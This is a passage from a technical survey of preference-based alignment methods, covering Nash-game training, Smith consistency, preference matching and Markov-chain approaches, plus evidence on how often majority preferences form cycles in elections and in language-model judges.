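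When preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, no rewards reproduce all the log-odds, but the log-odds game is still well defined. Shi and colleagues therefore call it a natural generalisation of the reward objective. In the example of five people choosing a colour, a fitted reward ranks red first, while the log-odds game gives blue, the Condorcet winner.

In that example, everyone prefers red to green, and the log-odds of 100% are infinite, so developers would have to cap the share at, say, 99% (and the opposite share at 1%). A symmetric cap preserves the condition.

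Large majorities also matter more under log-odds. Suppose answer 1 beats answer 2 in 99% of comparisons, while 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1 in 60%. The basic game plays answer 3 71% of the time, and the log-odds game plays it 85% of the time. If the 99% were really 99.9%, the basic game would barely change, but the log-odds game would raise answer 3's share to 89%. The equilibrium stays in the Smith set either way, but its proportions under log-odds depend on a difference that few datasets have enough labels per pair to measure.

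The win/lose payoff, at the opposite extreme, ignores margins. Every majority win earns the same payoff, every loss earns the same smaller payoff, and an answer against itself earns something in between. This function jumps at 1/2, so the continuity assumption fails, but Shi and colleagues prove separately that it is Smith consistent. When a member of the Smith set meets an outsider, the member earns the highest payoff in the game and the outsider earns the lowest. Moving probability from outsiders to a member that the rival sometimes plays therefore never lowers a player's payoff, and it raises the payoff whenever the rival plays that member.

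The payoffs for a win and a loss need not be equal in size here. A win could add 10 and a loss subtract 1, or the reverse. The counterexamples to the square-root and square payoffs both relied on narrow contests having almost the same payoff as even ones, which cannot happen when the payoff jumps at 1/2.

If wins and losses balance, the win/lose game is Kreweras's 1965 version of the maximal lottery. Its equilibrium policies never give a covered answer, a guarantee the basic game lacks. If a covers d, then a does at least as well as d against every answer and strictly better against d itself, so no equilibrium policy gives d.

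In the population split 42%, 33% and 25%, all three Smith-consistent payoffs leave out answer 4, but they divide the rest differently.

| Payoff | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference itself | 50% | 16% | 34% |
| Log-odds | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Win/lose | 33% | 33% | 33% |

### What a learned preference model has to get right

Shi and colleagues treat a learned preference model as a Ψ applied to the true preference. Taken literally, this is too simple, because a network can give different estimates for two pairs with the same true percentage. But the sufficiency proof never uses the fact that the payoff is a function of P. It uses two facts about the numbers in the payoff table:

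- the model's estimates for a pair, read in either order, sum to 1, with an answer scoring 1/2 against itself;
- every member of the true Smith set gets more than 1/2 against every answer outside it.

A policy can stay in the Smith set even if the model misestimates the size of every majority or reverses contests within the set. In the same population, 67% of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2. If the model estimated 40% instead, answer 2 would appear to beat every other answer, and training would lead to a policy that always gives it. That policy would stay in the Smith set, but it would never give answer 1, which the true equilibrium gives half the time. Smith consistency is robust to errors partly because it permits many errors of this kind.

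Some errors in comparisons between answers inside and outside the Smith set are also harmless. Answer 4 gets 42% against answer 1, and the equilibrium leaves answer 4 out unless the model estimates that share at more than 58%.

Getting the right winner in each contest depends on the data, while how developers build and use the model determines whether the two values for each pair sum to 1. Shi and colleagues warn that three published systems don't guarantee that sum.

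Munos and colleagues assume the property in their theory, but the network they trained doesn't enforce it. The network is a language model that takes a text followed by "Summary 1" and "Summary 2", and turns one output number into the probability that the first summary is better. Its estimate for one order of the summaries doesn't constrain its estimate for the other. As written, the training loss always puts the preferred summary first, so a network that always chose Summary 1 would minimise it. The trained network matched about 78% of held-out human judgements rather than 100%, so the actual training presumably varied the order. Varying the order would discourage the network from favouring one position but wouldn't rule it out.

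*LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) presents PairRanker, which chooses the best of several language models' answers to a prompt. PairRanker reads two candidates together and scores each, and the difference is its confidence that the first is better. Jiang and colleagues state that swapping the candidates might give inconsistent results, so they shuffle the order during training. When ranking answers, they run both orders, and their default method subtracts one confidence from the other. The resulting comparison is therefore antisymmetric, although a single reading is not.

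The third system, from *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), is a training method rather than a preference model. It samples several answers from the current policy, estimates how often each beats the others, and raises or lowers each answer's log-probability in proportion to its win rate minus 1/2. The estimates come from PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter model from the LLM-Blender project. The algorithm as stated has no step that reconciles PairRM's estimates for the two possible orders of a pair of answers, but it depends on them agreeing. If the two answers' win probabilities sum to 1 for each pair, the average win rate in the sample is exactly 1/2. If PairRM favoured whichever answer came first, the average would be higher, and the method would try to raise the probability of answers that are only average.

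The warning is therefore fair, but the defect is in how developers use a single reading and is easy to repair. If M(a, b) is the model's estimate with a shown first, developers can replace it with

(M(a, b) + 1 − M(b, a)) / 2,

which sums to 1 over the two orders and equals 1/2 for an answer against itself. The cost is a second reading of every pair.

### How much a position bias matters

A bias of the same size on every entry of the payoff table, including an answer against itself, only adds a constant and leaves the equilibrium unchanged. An uneven bias can move the equilibrium away from the majority's choice, and correcting only the diagonal can make a uniform bias uneven. Suppose 52% of people prefer a to b, and the preference model adds five points to whichever answer it sees first. If developers fix an answer's score against itself at 1/2, as Shi and colleagues suggest, but leave the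 other entries alone, the policy earns 0.57 for a against b and 0.53 for b against a, but only 0.50 when both players give the same answer. The policy then gains by differing from its rival, and at equilibrium it gives a only 30% of the time.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) also reports that a preference model trained on randomly ordered pairs still had some position bias, which training on freshly generated answers easily exploited. The researchers then compared M(a, b) with M(b, a) and used only the sign of the difference. This amounts to a balanced win/lose payoff, so it satisfies the first of the proof's two requirements.

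Developers can also build antisymmetry into the network. The general preference model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) represents each answer with pairs of numbers instead of a single reward. In the simplest case, each answer is a point on a circle, and the score of a against b is the sine of the angle from b to a. Swapping a and b reverses the angle, which flips the sign of the score. Three answers spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each beats the next with a score of 0.87, which the logistic function converts to a probability of about 70%. With enough pairs of numbers, the model can represent any antisymmetric table of scores.

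Because the network processes each answer separately, it needs no more forward passes than a reward model does. Shi and colleagues name antisymmetric designs as a direction for future work, but this one appeared about ten months before their paper. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies with it and learns how much weight to give each pair of coordinates for a given prompt, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) also builds on it. Antisymmetry does not help meet the second requirement, though. A Bradley–Terry reward model is antisymmetric by construction and can still rank the wrong answer first.

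### Ties, penalties and approximate play

When two answers tie at the top, there is no Condorcet winner, but always giving one of them is an equilibrium policy, so the result on mixing fails. The sufficiency proof for the Smith set still holds, as it does in the basic game. Separately, if annotators can label two answers as equal and developers count this as a win for neither, their shares of wins sum to less than 1. Counting it as half a win for each avoids this.

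Shi and colleagues leave penalties to future work. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the equilibrium of the KL-penalised game as a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but not always.

A penalty also makes the scale of the payoff matter. Doubling every payoff then has the same effect as halving τ, whereas without a penalty it changes nothing. Near an even split, the log-odds payoff changes four times as fast as the preference itself, so the same τ restrains the log-odds game only about a quarter as much. Two payoffs that are equally Smith consistent in theory can therefore lead to noticeably different models with the same τ.

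The theorem also assumes an exact equilibrium, while training produces an approximate one. Researchers measure the distance from equilibrium with the duality gap, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) defines for both the plain and the penalised game. In the plain game, the gap is twice the amount by which the best rival's score against the trained policy exceeds 1/2.

The sufficiency proof also limits how often an approximate equilibrium can give answers outside the Smith set. Suppose every member of the Smith set gets at least a share m against every outsider, and the policy gives outsiders with probability q. The same policy with the outsiders removed then scores at least 1/2 + q(m − 1/2) against the original. If no rival scores more than 51% against the original, q can be at most 0.01/(m − 1/2). In the population split 42%, 33% and 25%, m is 58%, so the policy could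 still give answer 4 up to 12.5% of the time. If the narrowest win over an outsider were 51:49, the limit would be 100%, so the policy could give only outside answers.

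## Whether a Nash game can match preferences

No payoff that makes a game Smith consistent can also make it match preferences. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and no two answers have the same reward, the answer with the highest reward beats every other and is the only member of the Smith set. Smith consistency then requires the model to always give that answer, but preference matching requires it to give every answer some of the time. No training method can satisfy both criteria on such a prompt if it has at least two answers.

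Smith consistency and preference matching can disagree widely. In the drinks example, Smith consistency requires coffee 100% of the time and matching requires it 67% of the time. With a thousand almost equally popular answers, the Smith set still contains only one answer, and the matching policy gives that answer about 0.1% of the time. Kim and colleagues prove that the same kind of conflict arises for shares of first choices.

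Weaker versions of the two criteria can both hold. Good's version of the Smith set can use a required majority above 50%, and a model could match preferences among the answers in that larger set. If the required majority is 90%, coffee, tea and water all stay in the set and keep their proportions, while an answer that loses 95:5 to each of them is excluded.

A payoff that matches preferences would therefore have to fail Smith consistency. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff can match preferences.

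### What the theorem assumes

Let π be the target, a policy that gives each of n answers a positive probability. In the payoff table, the entry for answers i and j is what the trained policy earns when it gives i and the rival gives j. The theorem concerns whether a single rule that meets two conditions can fill in the table so that π is the equilibrium policy, whatever π is.

- Every diagonal entry is the same constant C, because an answer against itself is always an even contest.
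- Every other entry is f(π_i/π_j), where f is one smooth function that does not depend on π or n.

The ratio condition reflects the information that comparisons provide. Under the Bradley–Terry model, P(i over j) equals x/(1 + x), where x = π_i/π_j, so the payoff in every game with a smooth Ψ is a smooth function of this ratio, f(x) = Ψ(x/(1 + x)). Comparisons don't give π_i itself, because computing it requires a sum over every possible answer.

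Shi and colleagues also require π to be the only equilibrium policy. Otherwise a table with the same number in every entry would qualify, because it makes every policy an equilibrium policy.

The result depends largely on the condition that f must not depend on n. With exactly two answers, the smooth payoff Ψ(t) = (1 − t)(t − 1/2)² matches every split. For a 70:30 split, the payoff is 0.012 for giving the popular answer against the unpopular one, 0.028 for the reverse, and zero when both players give the same answer. A policy that gives the popular answer with probability p has an expected payoff of 0.028(1 − p) if the other player gives the popular answer and 0.012p if the other player gives the unpopular one. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 0.7. The same payoff fails with three answers. If the target is 50%, 30% and 20%, the equilibrium policy gives the answers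 45%, 0% and 55% of the time.

### How the proof works

Call the policy's average payoff when the rival always gives answer j the score of column j:

S_j = C·π_j + the sum over i ≠ j of π_i · f(π_i/π_j).

1. **Every column must have the same score.** The target uses every answer, so the rival's equilibrium strategy must hold all n answers to the same payoff, the value of the game. Suppose that strategy never uses answer m. There are n − 1 independent ways to shift probability among n answers, and changing the other n − 1 column scores by equal amounts uses up only n − 2 of them. So some small shift changes those scores equally. The change must be zero, because the rival's strategy uses only those columns and still holds the policy to the same payoff. Either this shift or its reverse does not lower column m, which gives a second equilibrium policy and contradicts uniqueness. The rival therefore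 uses every answer, and this requires every column score to equal the value of the game.

2. **The scores must stay equal when the target changes.** Take at least five answers and move a little probability from answer b to answer a. Answer a adds π_a · f(π_a/π_j) to column j, and this changes with π_a at the rate h(π_a/π_j), where h(x) = f(x) + x·f′(x). For any two other columns j and m,

 h(π_a/π_j) − h(π_b/π_j) = h(π_a/π_m) − h(π_b/π_m).

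 Rearranging shows that h(π_a/π_j) − h(π_a/π_m) has the same value for answer b, so it does not depend on the answer's probability.

3. **This determines f.** Replace π_a with x and differentiate h(x/π_j) − h(x/π_m), which must give zero. It follows that u·h′(u) has the same value at u = x/π_j and u = x/π_m. These can be any two positive numbers, so u·h′(u) is a constant, A, and h is A·log x plus another constant. Since h is the derivative of x·f(x), integrating gives

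 f(x) = A·log x + C3 + C2/x.

4. **The columns rule out everything but a constant.** Substituting f into the column score gives

 S_j = (a part that is the same for every column) + (C − C3 + (n − 1)·C2)·π_j − A·log π_j.

These scores are equal for every target only if A = 0 and C3 = C + (n − 1)·C2. The constants cannot depend on n, so C2 = 0 and f(x) = C. Every payoff is then the same, so the equilibrium is not unique.

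The published proof instead lets x shrink towards zero and concludes that h is constant, which assumes that h stays finite near zero. This holds for any payoff that is smooth on the whole range from 0 to 1, but not for the log-odds payoff, which is log x. Step 4 covers the log-odds case, because the column scores then differ by −log π_j.

Shi and colleagues leave open whether a payoff that is continuous but not smooth could match preferences. It could not, because a version of the argument works without derivatives. Each answer contributes to the difference between two column scores by an amount that depends on that answer's probability. Moving any amount of probability from one answer to another must leave the sum of their two contributions unchanged, and a continuous function with this property is a straight line. Averaging x·f(x) over ratios close to x gives a smooth function that meets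 the same condition, so step 3 applies to it. As the range of ratios narrows, these averages approach the original function, which must therefore have the same form.

### Two payoff tables that do match

Matching becomes possible if the payoffs can use information that comparisons don't supply. In one of two examples from Shi and colleagues, the payoff is −π_j/π_i, with n added on the diagonal. For a target of 50%, 30% and 20%, this gives the following table.

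| | Rival gives 1 | Rival gives 2 | Rival gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy gives 1** | 2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| **Policy gives 2** | −1.67 | 2 | −0.67 |
| **Policy gives 3** | −2.5 | −1.5 | 2 |

If the rival always gives answer 1, the target policy earns 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1.67 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0. It also earns 0 if the rival always gives answer 2 or always gives answer 3. No policy earns more than 0 against a rival that gives the three answers 19%, 32% and 48% of the time, so the target is an equilibrium policy. No other policy earns exactly 0 against each of the three answers.

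Under the Bradley–Terry model, π_j/π_i is the odds that people prefer the rival's answer, so developers could estimate the off-diagonal entries. The difficulty is the diagonal, where the policy earns 2 for giving the same answer as the rival. This bonus makes the policy spread its probability across answers. Without the added n, it would always give answer 1.

The bonus has to be exactly the right size. If developers add 10 instead of 3, the equilibrium policy becomes 39%, 32% and 29%, and larger bonuses push it closer to an even split. For text, n is enormous. OPT-1.3B's vocabulary, for example, allows about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. The bonus also applies only when both players produce exactly the same text, which almost never happens with long samples, so a training run would rarely encounter the term needed to match preferences.

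No other choice of f avoids the problem because, by Steps 1 to 4, this is the only table that satisfies the ratio condition for every target when there are five or more answers, up to rescaling and adding a constant.

The other example has a payoff of π_i + π_j, minus 1 on the diagonal. For the same target, every column scores 0.38. This table doesn't use n, but it requires the target probabilities. Developers who knew those probabilities could use their logarithms as rewards and would not need a game. The table is also symmetric, so the policy earns the same for giving coffee against tea as for giving tea against coffee, which makes the payoff hard to interpret as a preference.

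### Adding an entropy bonus

The theorem covers only fixed payoff tables. Shi and colleagues suggest that a regulariser may be crucial for matching, but they do not analyse one. For one payoff the analysis is short. Take the log-odds game and give each player an entropy bonus of weight 1, writing H for entropy:

max over π, min over π′, of E[log(P(y over y′)/P(y′ over y))] + H(π) − H(π′).

Under the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds equal r(y) − r(y′), so the objective becomes

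(E[r(y)] + H(π)) − (E[r(y′)] + H(π′)).

The first bracket depends only on the policy and the second only on the rival. Each player therefore maximises its own bracket, which is the objective that Xiao and colleagues derived for matching with a reward. The matching policy is its only maximum, so both players match preferences at the game's only equilibrium. In the drinks example, each bracket reaches 1.41 and the value of the game is 0.

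Here the entropy bonus alone produces the match. The game adds something only when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, and in that case there is no agreed target to match. Shi and colleagues list defining such a target as an open problem.

The entropy weight of 1 is right only when the payoff is the log-odds of the preference. If the payoff is the preference itself and the entropy bonus has weight τ, two answers that split preferences P to 1 − P get log-odds of (P − 1/2)/τ at equilibrium, but matching requires log(P/(1 − P)). For nearly even splits, τ = 0.25 gives almost the right result, but a 90:10 split needs τ = 0.18, so no single weight is right for every split. At τ = 0.25, a 70:30 split becomes 69:31, a 90:10 split becomes 83:17 and a 99:1 split becomes 88:12. Nash training with this bonus would come close to matching on contested questions and give small minorities too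 much probability.

When the usual KL penalty replaces the entropy bonus, the log-odds game has the same bias towards the reference model as reward-based training does.

### Letting comparisons drive a random walk

Another way to match preferences requires no game or reward. At each step, a randomly chosen person compares the current answer with a randomly proposed one, and the answer they prefer becomes the current one. Repeating this step produces a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. In the long run, the chain spends a stable share of its time on each answer, and these shares make up its stationary distribution.

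Under the Bradley–Terry model, that distribution is the matching policy. If the chain visits answers in the matching proportions, it moves from i to j at a rate proportional to

π_i · P(j over i) = π_i · π_j / (π_i + π_j).

Swapping i and j changes nothing, so the flow is equal in each direction, a condition called detailed balance, and the proportions stay the same. In the drinks example, coffee has 67% of the probability and loses 27% of its comparisons with tea, while tea has 24% and loses 73%. Multiplying each drink's probability by its loss rate gives about 18% for both.

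The chain must stay where it is whenever the current answer wins. *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), an encyclopedia of network measures, gives the transition rule with the same divisor for every answer, and the chain stays in place with any leftover probability. If each answer had its own divisor, so that the chain moved at every step, the drinks would get 40%, 38% and 22% instead of 67%, 24% and 9%.

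Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012) used this walk in *Rank Centrality* to score items from recorded comparisons. They proved that, for n items, it recovers Bradley–Terry scores accurately from slightly more than n log n randomly chosen pairs, which is close to the fewest that any method needs. In experiments, its error was essentially the same as that of maximum likelihood. Psychologists have also had people decide each step, in a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo with People. As *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020) describes it, a participant chooses between the current item and a proposed one. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) replaces the participant with a vision-language model and changes one feature of the item at a time.

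The chain can run without a value for n, but its proposals must be symmetric, meaning that it is as likely to propose j from i as i from j. Drawing proposals uniformly from all possible texts would be symmetric, but almost all of them would be nonsense. If the proposals come from a reference model μ, detailed balance gives probabilities proportional to μ(y) · exp(r(y)), the same distribution that reward-based training with a KL penalty gives at τ = 1. With the earlier reference model that favours tea, the chain would suggest tea most often.

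The chain also isn't Smith consistent when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. In the population split 42%, 33% and 25%, if the chain proposes each answer equally often, it gives the four answers 30%, 28%, 22% and 19% of the time. It gives answer 4 19% of the time even though that answer loses a majority vote to each of the others.

### The 2026 Markov chain proposal

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) proposes a different chain for language models. Given a current answer x, the chain draws the next answer y with probability proportional to μ(y) · exp(U(x, y)), where the utility U is larger when people are more likely to prefer y to x. There is no separate step in which someone accepts or rejects y.

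If U is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the current answer's reward is the same for every next answer and cancels, so the chain reaches its stationary distribution in one step. Koriyama and Liang show that this distribution is again proportional to μ(y) · exp(r(y)), and that the KL-penalised game and reward-based training lead to the same distribution. So their chain matches preferences only if the reference model is uniform, and otherwise has the same bias as the KL penalty.

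The three methods differ when no reward can explain the preferences. Koriyama and Liang measure this failure by the distance between U and the closest sum of a function of x and a function of y. The distance is zero under Bradley–Terry with log-odds, and it is log 2, or 0.69, for the three-answer cycle with two-thirds majorities. They prove that the chain always converges and that a smaller distance guarantees faster convergence. For this cycle, each step removes at least 31% of the remaining gap to the stationary distribution.

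When the distance is small, the chain and the penalised game give nearly the same policy, and the difference between them shrinks faster than the distance does. In a simulation with 20 answers, the two policies were almost identical. The first step of each method approximately reproduces reward-based training, with each answer's average utility as its reward. Both methods make their main correction for cycles by the second step, so later rounds of compute-intensive training may add little.

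An advantage of the chain is that it can respond to a rejected answer. Suppose three annotators' rankings form a cycle, and one of them keeps asking until the model gives their favourite. The equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time, so this takes three attempts on average. If the model always moves to the answer that most annotators prefer to the last one, it takes two on average.

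Koriyama and Liang have not run the method on a language model, which would require a sampler that can draw from the reweighted reference model for any current answer. They leave that and the question of which voting criteria the chain satisfies to future work.

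## How often majorities form cycles

If one answer beats every other by majority (a Condorcet winner), the Nash game gives that answer, and a reward fitted to majority labels also ranks it first. The case for using a game instead of a reward therefore depends largely on how often people's preferences have no Condorcet winner. Preference matching differs from both methods even when there is one, because if people split 51:49 between two answers, matching keeps that split while the other methods favor the majority answer.

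### Few annotators and many answers

The main argument that cycles are common comes from two probability theorems by Liu and colleagues, in a paper accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*. They suppose that m annotators each rank the same n answers, and they define P(a over b) as the share of annotators who rank a above b. The theorems keep m fixed and let n grow.

The simplest model of random rankings, impartial culture, assumes that each annotator is equally likely to produce any ranking, so the population as a whole favours no answer. The more general Luce model gives each answer a positive weight λ. An annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, removes it, picks second place from the remaining answers in the same way, and continues until every answer is ranked. Equal weights give impartial culture.

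An equivalent description makes the proofs easier. Each annotator has one random alarm clock per answer and ranks the answers in the order the clocks ring. The clocks of answers with larger weights tend to ring sooner.

The first theorem shows that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, for any m of three or more. Because the clocks are independent, we can divide the answers into separate groups of three whose outcomes are also independent. With three annotators and impartial culture, 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings form a cycle, so a group has no cycle with probability 17/18. With 100 answers there are 33 such groups, and the probability that none has a cycle is 15%. The true probability of avoiding cycles is far lower, because we left out every triple that takes answers from different groups. On average, about 9,000 of the 161,700 triples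 among 100 answers form a cycle.

With four annotators, majorities can form a cycle only among four or more answers. A cycle of three answers would need at least three annotators to agree with each of its three majorities, or nine agreements in total. Each annotator's ranking can agree with at most two of those majorities, so four annotators can produce at most eight agreements.

By the second theorem, a Condorcet winner exists with probability of order n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. This order is n^(−1/2) for three annotators, n^(−2/3) for five and n^(−1) for any even number, since a tie is enough to prevent a winner.

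For three annotators, a rough calculation gives the same rate. An answer is the Condorcet winner if no rival ranks above it on two of the three lists. If x answers rank above it on one list and x′ on another, about x·x′/n rivals will rank above it on both. So a winner typically has at most about √n answers above it on each list. A given answer ranks that high on one list with probability about 1/√n, and on all three with probability about n^(−3/2). Any of the n answers could be the winner, so the probability that one exists is about n · n^(−3/2) = n^(−1/2).

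Under impartial culture with three annotators, a Condorcet winner exists about 89% of the time with four answers, 68% with ten, 26% with 100 and 9% with 1,000. Lisa Sauermann proved the exact rate for an odd number of annotators under impartial culture in 2022. Liu and colleagues extended her result to unequal weights, provided all the weights lie between two fixed positive numbers.

The explicit upper bound is very loose. For three annotators and equal weights, it falls below 1 only at around 10^30 answers. The simulations, which cover three to six annotators and 100 to 400 answers with a million runs per setting, are better evidence for realistic sizes. In them, the probability that a chosen answer wins falls at the predicted rate. In most settings one answer has more weight than the rest, but never more than 1.65 times as much, so at most 62% of people prefer it to any given rival.

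### What the theorems assume about people

Under the Luce model, an annotator ranks answer a above answer b with probability λ(a)/(λ(a) + λ(b)), where λ is an answer's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with λ = exp(r), where r is the reward. The population that supplies the annotators therefore has no cycle, and a single reward reproduces every pairwise percentage exactly. Cycles appear only because the panel is a small sample of that population. Reward modelling works best under these conditions, since a Bradley–Terry fit to enough labels would recover the weights.

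In the drinks example, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, a panel of three people who each rank all three drinks produces a cycle 1.1% of the time. If the rewards were equal, the figure would be 5.6%. With the original rewards, a panel of 101 would produce a cycle less than once in 100,000 tries.

Liu and colleagues find it surprising that the result holds even when one answer has a much larger weight than the others. It holds because three people are too few to represent such a preference. Suppose the favourite has 100 times the weight of each of 9,900 rivals. In the whole population, 99% of people prefer it to any given rival. On a panel of three, about three rivals will beat it on average, because with so many rivals a few are likely to rank above it on two of the three lists. On a panel of 15, it would almost never lose to any rival.

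The paper also concludes that Nash training preserves minority preferences without explicit regularisation, because the equilibrium is a mixed strategy whenever there is no Condorcet winner. Under the Luce model, however, the mixture depends on which few people happened to be on the panel. A new panel from the same population would produce a different mixture, and neither mixture would match the proportions in which people prefer the answers.

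The theorem fixes the annotator pool and increases the number of answers, although Dong and colleagues describe it as showing that cycles become almost certain as the pool grows. The effect of a larger pool depends on the weights. When they all differ, cycles become rarer and eventually vanish. Under impartial culture, every contest is exactly even in the population, so a larger pool does not make either answer more likely to win. The probability of a cycle among three answers then rises from 5.6% with three annotators to a limit of 8.8% as the pool grows.

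In another result, up to 49 annotators on a panel of 101 can have any rankings. If the others follow the Luce model, the probability of a Condorcet winner still goes to zero as n grows. The result therefore assumes that most annotators come from a population without cycles.

Three answers can be ranked in six ways, so a population's preferences can be described by the share of people who hold each ranking. When Liu and colleagues drew these six shares at random, with every combination equally likely, about 6% of the draws produced a majority cycle. More annotators would not remove these cycles, because they are in the preferences of the whole population. But there is no reason to think that real populations are spread evenly over all possible combinations, so 6% is a useful reference point, not an estimate of how often real majorities form cycles.

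Smith consistency excludes the least where cycles are most common. Liu and colleagues conjecture that, under both impartial culture and the Luce model, the probability that the Smith set contains every answer approaches 1 as n grows. If they are right, the criterion could no longer distinguish the two training methods when n is large.

People also rank far fewer answers than there are in the theorem. In a well-known procedure, one annotator ranks four to nine answers. Three such annotators with no systematic preferences would still produce a Condorcet winner about 89% of the time with four answers and about 70% with nine, and real preferences would usually raise those figures. Training explores far more answers than anyone ranks, but many of them are nearly equally good. Cycles among those are plausible in any finite set of labels, but choosing the wrong one does little harm because people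 hardly distinguish them.

### Cycles in elections

Elections offer the most evidence about real majorities, but most record only each voter's first choice, which cannot reveal a cycle. Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), cited by Liu and colleagues, found a cycle in a poll about which politician Danish voters wanted as prime minister. Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet’s paradox*, reports that some scholars consider the paradox very relevant and others practically irrelevant.

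Ranked ballots now make larger counts possible. *BallotRank* (2026) covers US ranked-choice elections and polls from the free website Condorcet Internet Voting Service. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* reports separate counts by Andrew Myers, who runs the voting service. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) covers 1,171 elections, most of them for several seats. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) combines ballots with other kinds of rankings, such as sports results and city rankings.

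| Data | Source | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| 538 US ranked-choice elections | *BallotRank* | 99.6% |
| 1,171 ranked-ballot elections | *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* | 98.9% |
| 22,309 online polls of all sizes | *BallotRank* | 73.6% |
| Online polls with at least 10 votes | Electowiki | 83% |
| Online polls with at least 300 votes | Electowiki | 98.8% |
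| Mixed collection of rankings | *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* | 86% |
| City rankings within that collection | *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* | 37% |

Political elections almost always have a Condorcet winner. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found that ranked-choice voting almost always elected the Condorcet winner. Electowiki reports one cycle among 189 US elections from those years, in a 2021 Minneapolis city council race.

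In the online polls, a missing Condorcet winner often isn't evidence of lasting disagreement. A winner exists in 83% of polls with at least 10 votes and in 98.8% of those with at least 300. We would expect this increase if most failures came from ties and small samples, although large polls may also ask different kinds of questions.

In a further 8% of the mixed collection's elections, some option beats or ties with every other. In the remaining 6%, every option loses to another, which is possible only if there is a cycle. Among the city rankings, the same two shares are 28% and 35%. Cycles are therefore common in some kinds of data, even if political elections rarely have them.

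One reason is that political opinion is often roughly one-dimensional. Suppose we can place the options on a line so that each voter likes options less the further they are from that voter's favourite in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite then beats every other option. Against an option to its left, for example, it gets the votes of the median voter and everyone whose favourite lies further right, who together are a majority.

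*Map of Elections* (2024) compares many models of voters' preferences using 480 simulated elections, 55% of which have a Condorcet winner. Under some models nearly all the elections have one, but only one impartial-culture election does. People's preferences might be single-peaked when answers differ mainly in length, but answers that also differ in tone and content need not fit on a single line, so the low rates of cycles in politics may not apply to them.

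Low cycle rates alone would not show that rewards rank the Condorcet winner highest, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit follows Borda scores, and the Borda winner can be a different option. *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners* reconstructs possible preferences in seven elections from approval ballots, on which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable. Majorities formed a consistent ranking in six of the elections. The paper reports strong evidence that the approval winner was always the Borda winner, and also the Condorcet winner whenever there was one. The Borda and Condorcet winners therefore appear to have coincided whenever both existed, though seven elections is a small sample.

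### People comparing model answers

Direct counts of majority cycles in human judgements of model answers are scarce because finding one requires at least three answers to the same prompt, comparisons of all the pairs, and several people per pair. Datasets with a single annotator per comparison can contain cycles of labels, but these are weak evidence of what most people prefer.

Much of the evidence is indirect. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* describes human preferences as often cyclic and reports that a preference model with a separate cyclic part improved results by 1.23% on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, with one small base model. But a more flexible model can predict preferences better for many reasons, and the paper highlights its model's advantage on questions where several answers are equally good, which involve ties rather than cycles.

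Dong and colleagues used human judgements to measure the agreement cost, which is the part of a reward model's loss that no single score can remove. This does not measure how often cycles occur either. The agreement cost is positive in the earlier example with preferences of 90%, 90% and 85%, where the majorities still agree on the ranking a-b-c. Evidence against the Bradley–Terry formula is therefore not evidence of cycles.

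Their theory does include a definition that could be used to count cycles. A triple is a cycle only if each of its three majorities exceeds one half by at least a chosen margin δ. With δ set to five percentage points, a ring of 51% majorities would not count, but a ring of 60% majorities would.

### Language-model judges

Developers increasingly use language models to compare answers, and researchers have tested these judges for cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) takes three models' answers to each instruction, has a judge compare every pair, and calculates the share of instructions on which the verdicts are inconsistent. This share doesn't distinguish near misses from clear reversals. A judge that prefers A to B and B to C with probability 1 counts as inconsistent whether it prefers A to C with probability 0.49 or 0. The paper therefore also measures how far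 the verdicts are from consistency.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, measured how often a judge model's preferences among several answers to a prompt contained a cycle of any length, and how often no answer beat all the others. They took 100 prompts, each with its own checklist of requirements, generated answers with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared them using Qwen3-14B, a larger open model. The judge scored each pair in both orders on a five-point scale, and the researchers averaged five runs to reduce noise.

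Cycles and prompts without a Condorcet winner were both frequent once there were enough answers to compare. Both became less common, but did not disappear, when the judge assessed each checklist item separately instead of the whole checklist at once. Zhang and colleagues point out that a prompt can have a cycle and still have a Condorcet winner, because the cycle may involve only weak answers. For Smith consistency, the share of prompts without a Condorcet winner matters more than the share with cycles.

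The share of prompts with any cycle depends heavily on how many answers each prompt has. Four answers make 4 triples, eight make 56 and sixteen make 560. If 1% of triples formed cycles, a prompt with sixteen answers would have 5.6 cyclic triples on average. The share of triples that are cyclic is easier to compare between experiments. A judge that decided every comparison by tossing a coin would produce cycles in 25% of triples.

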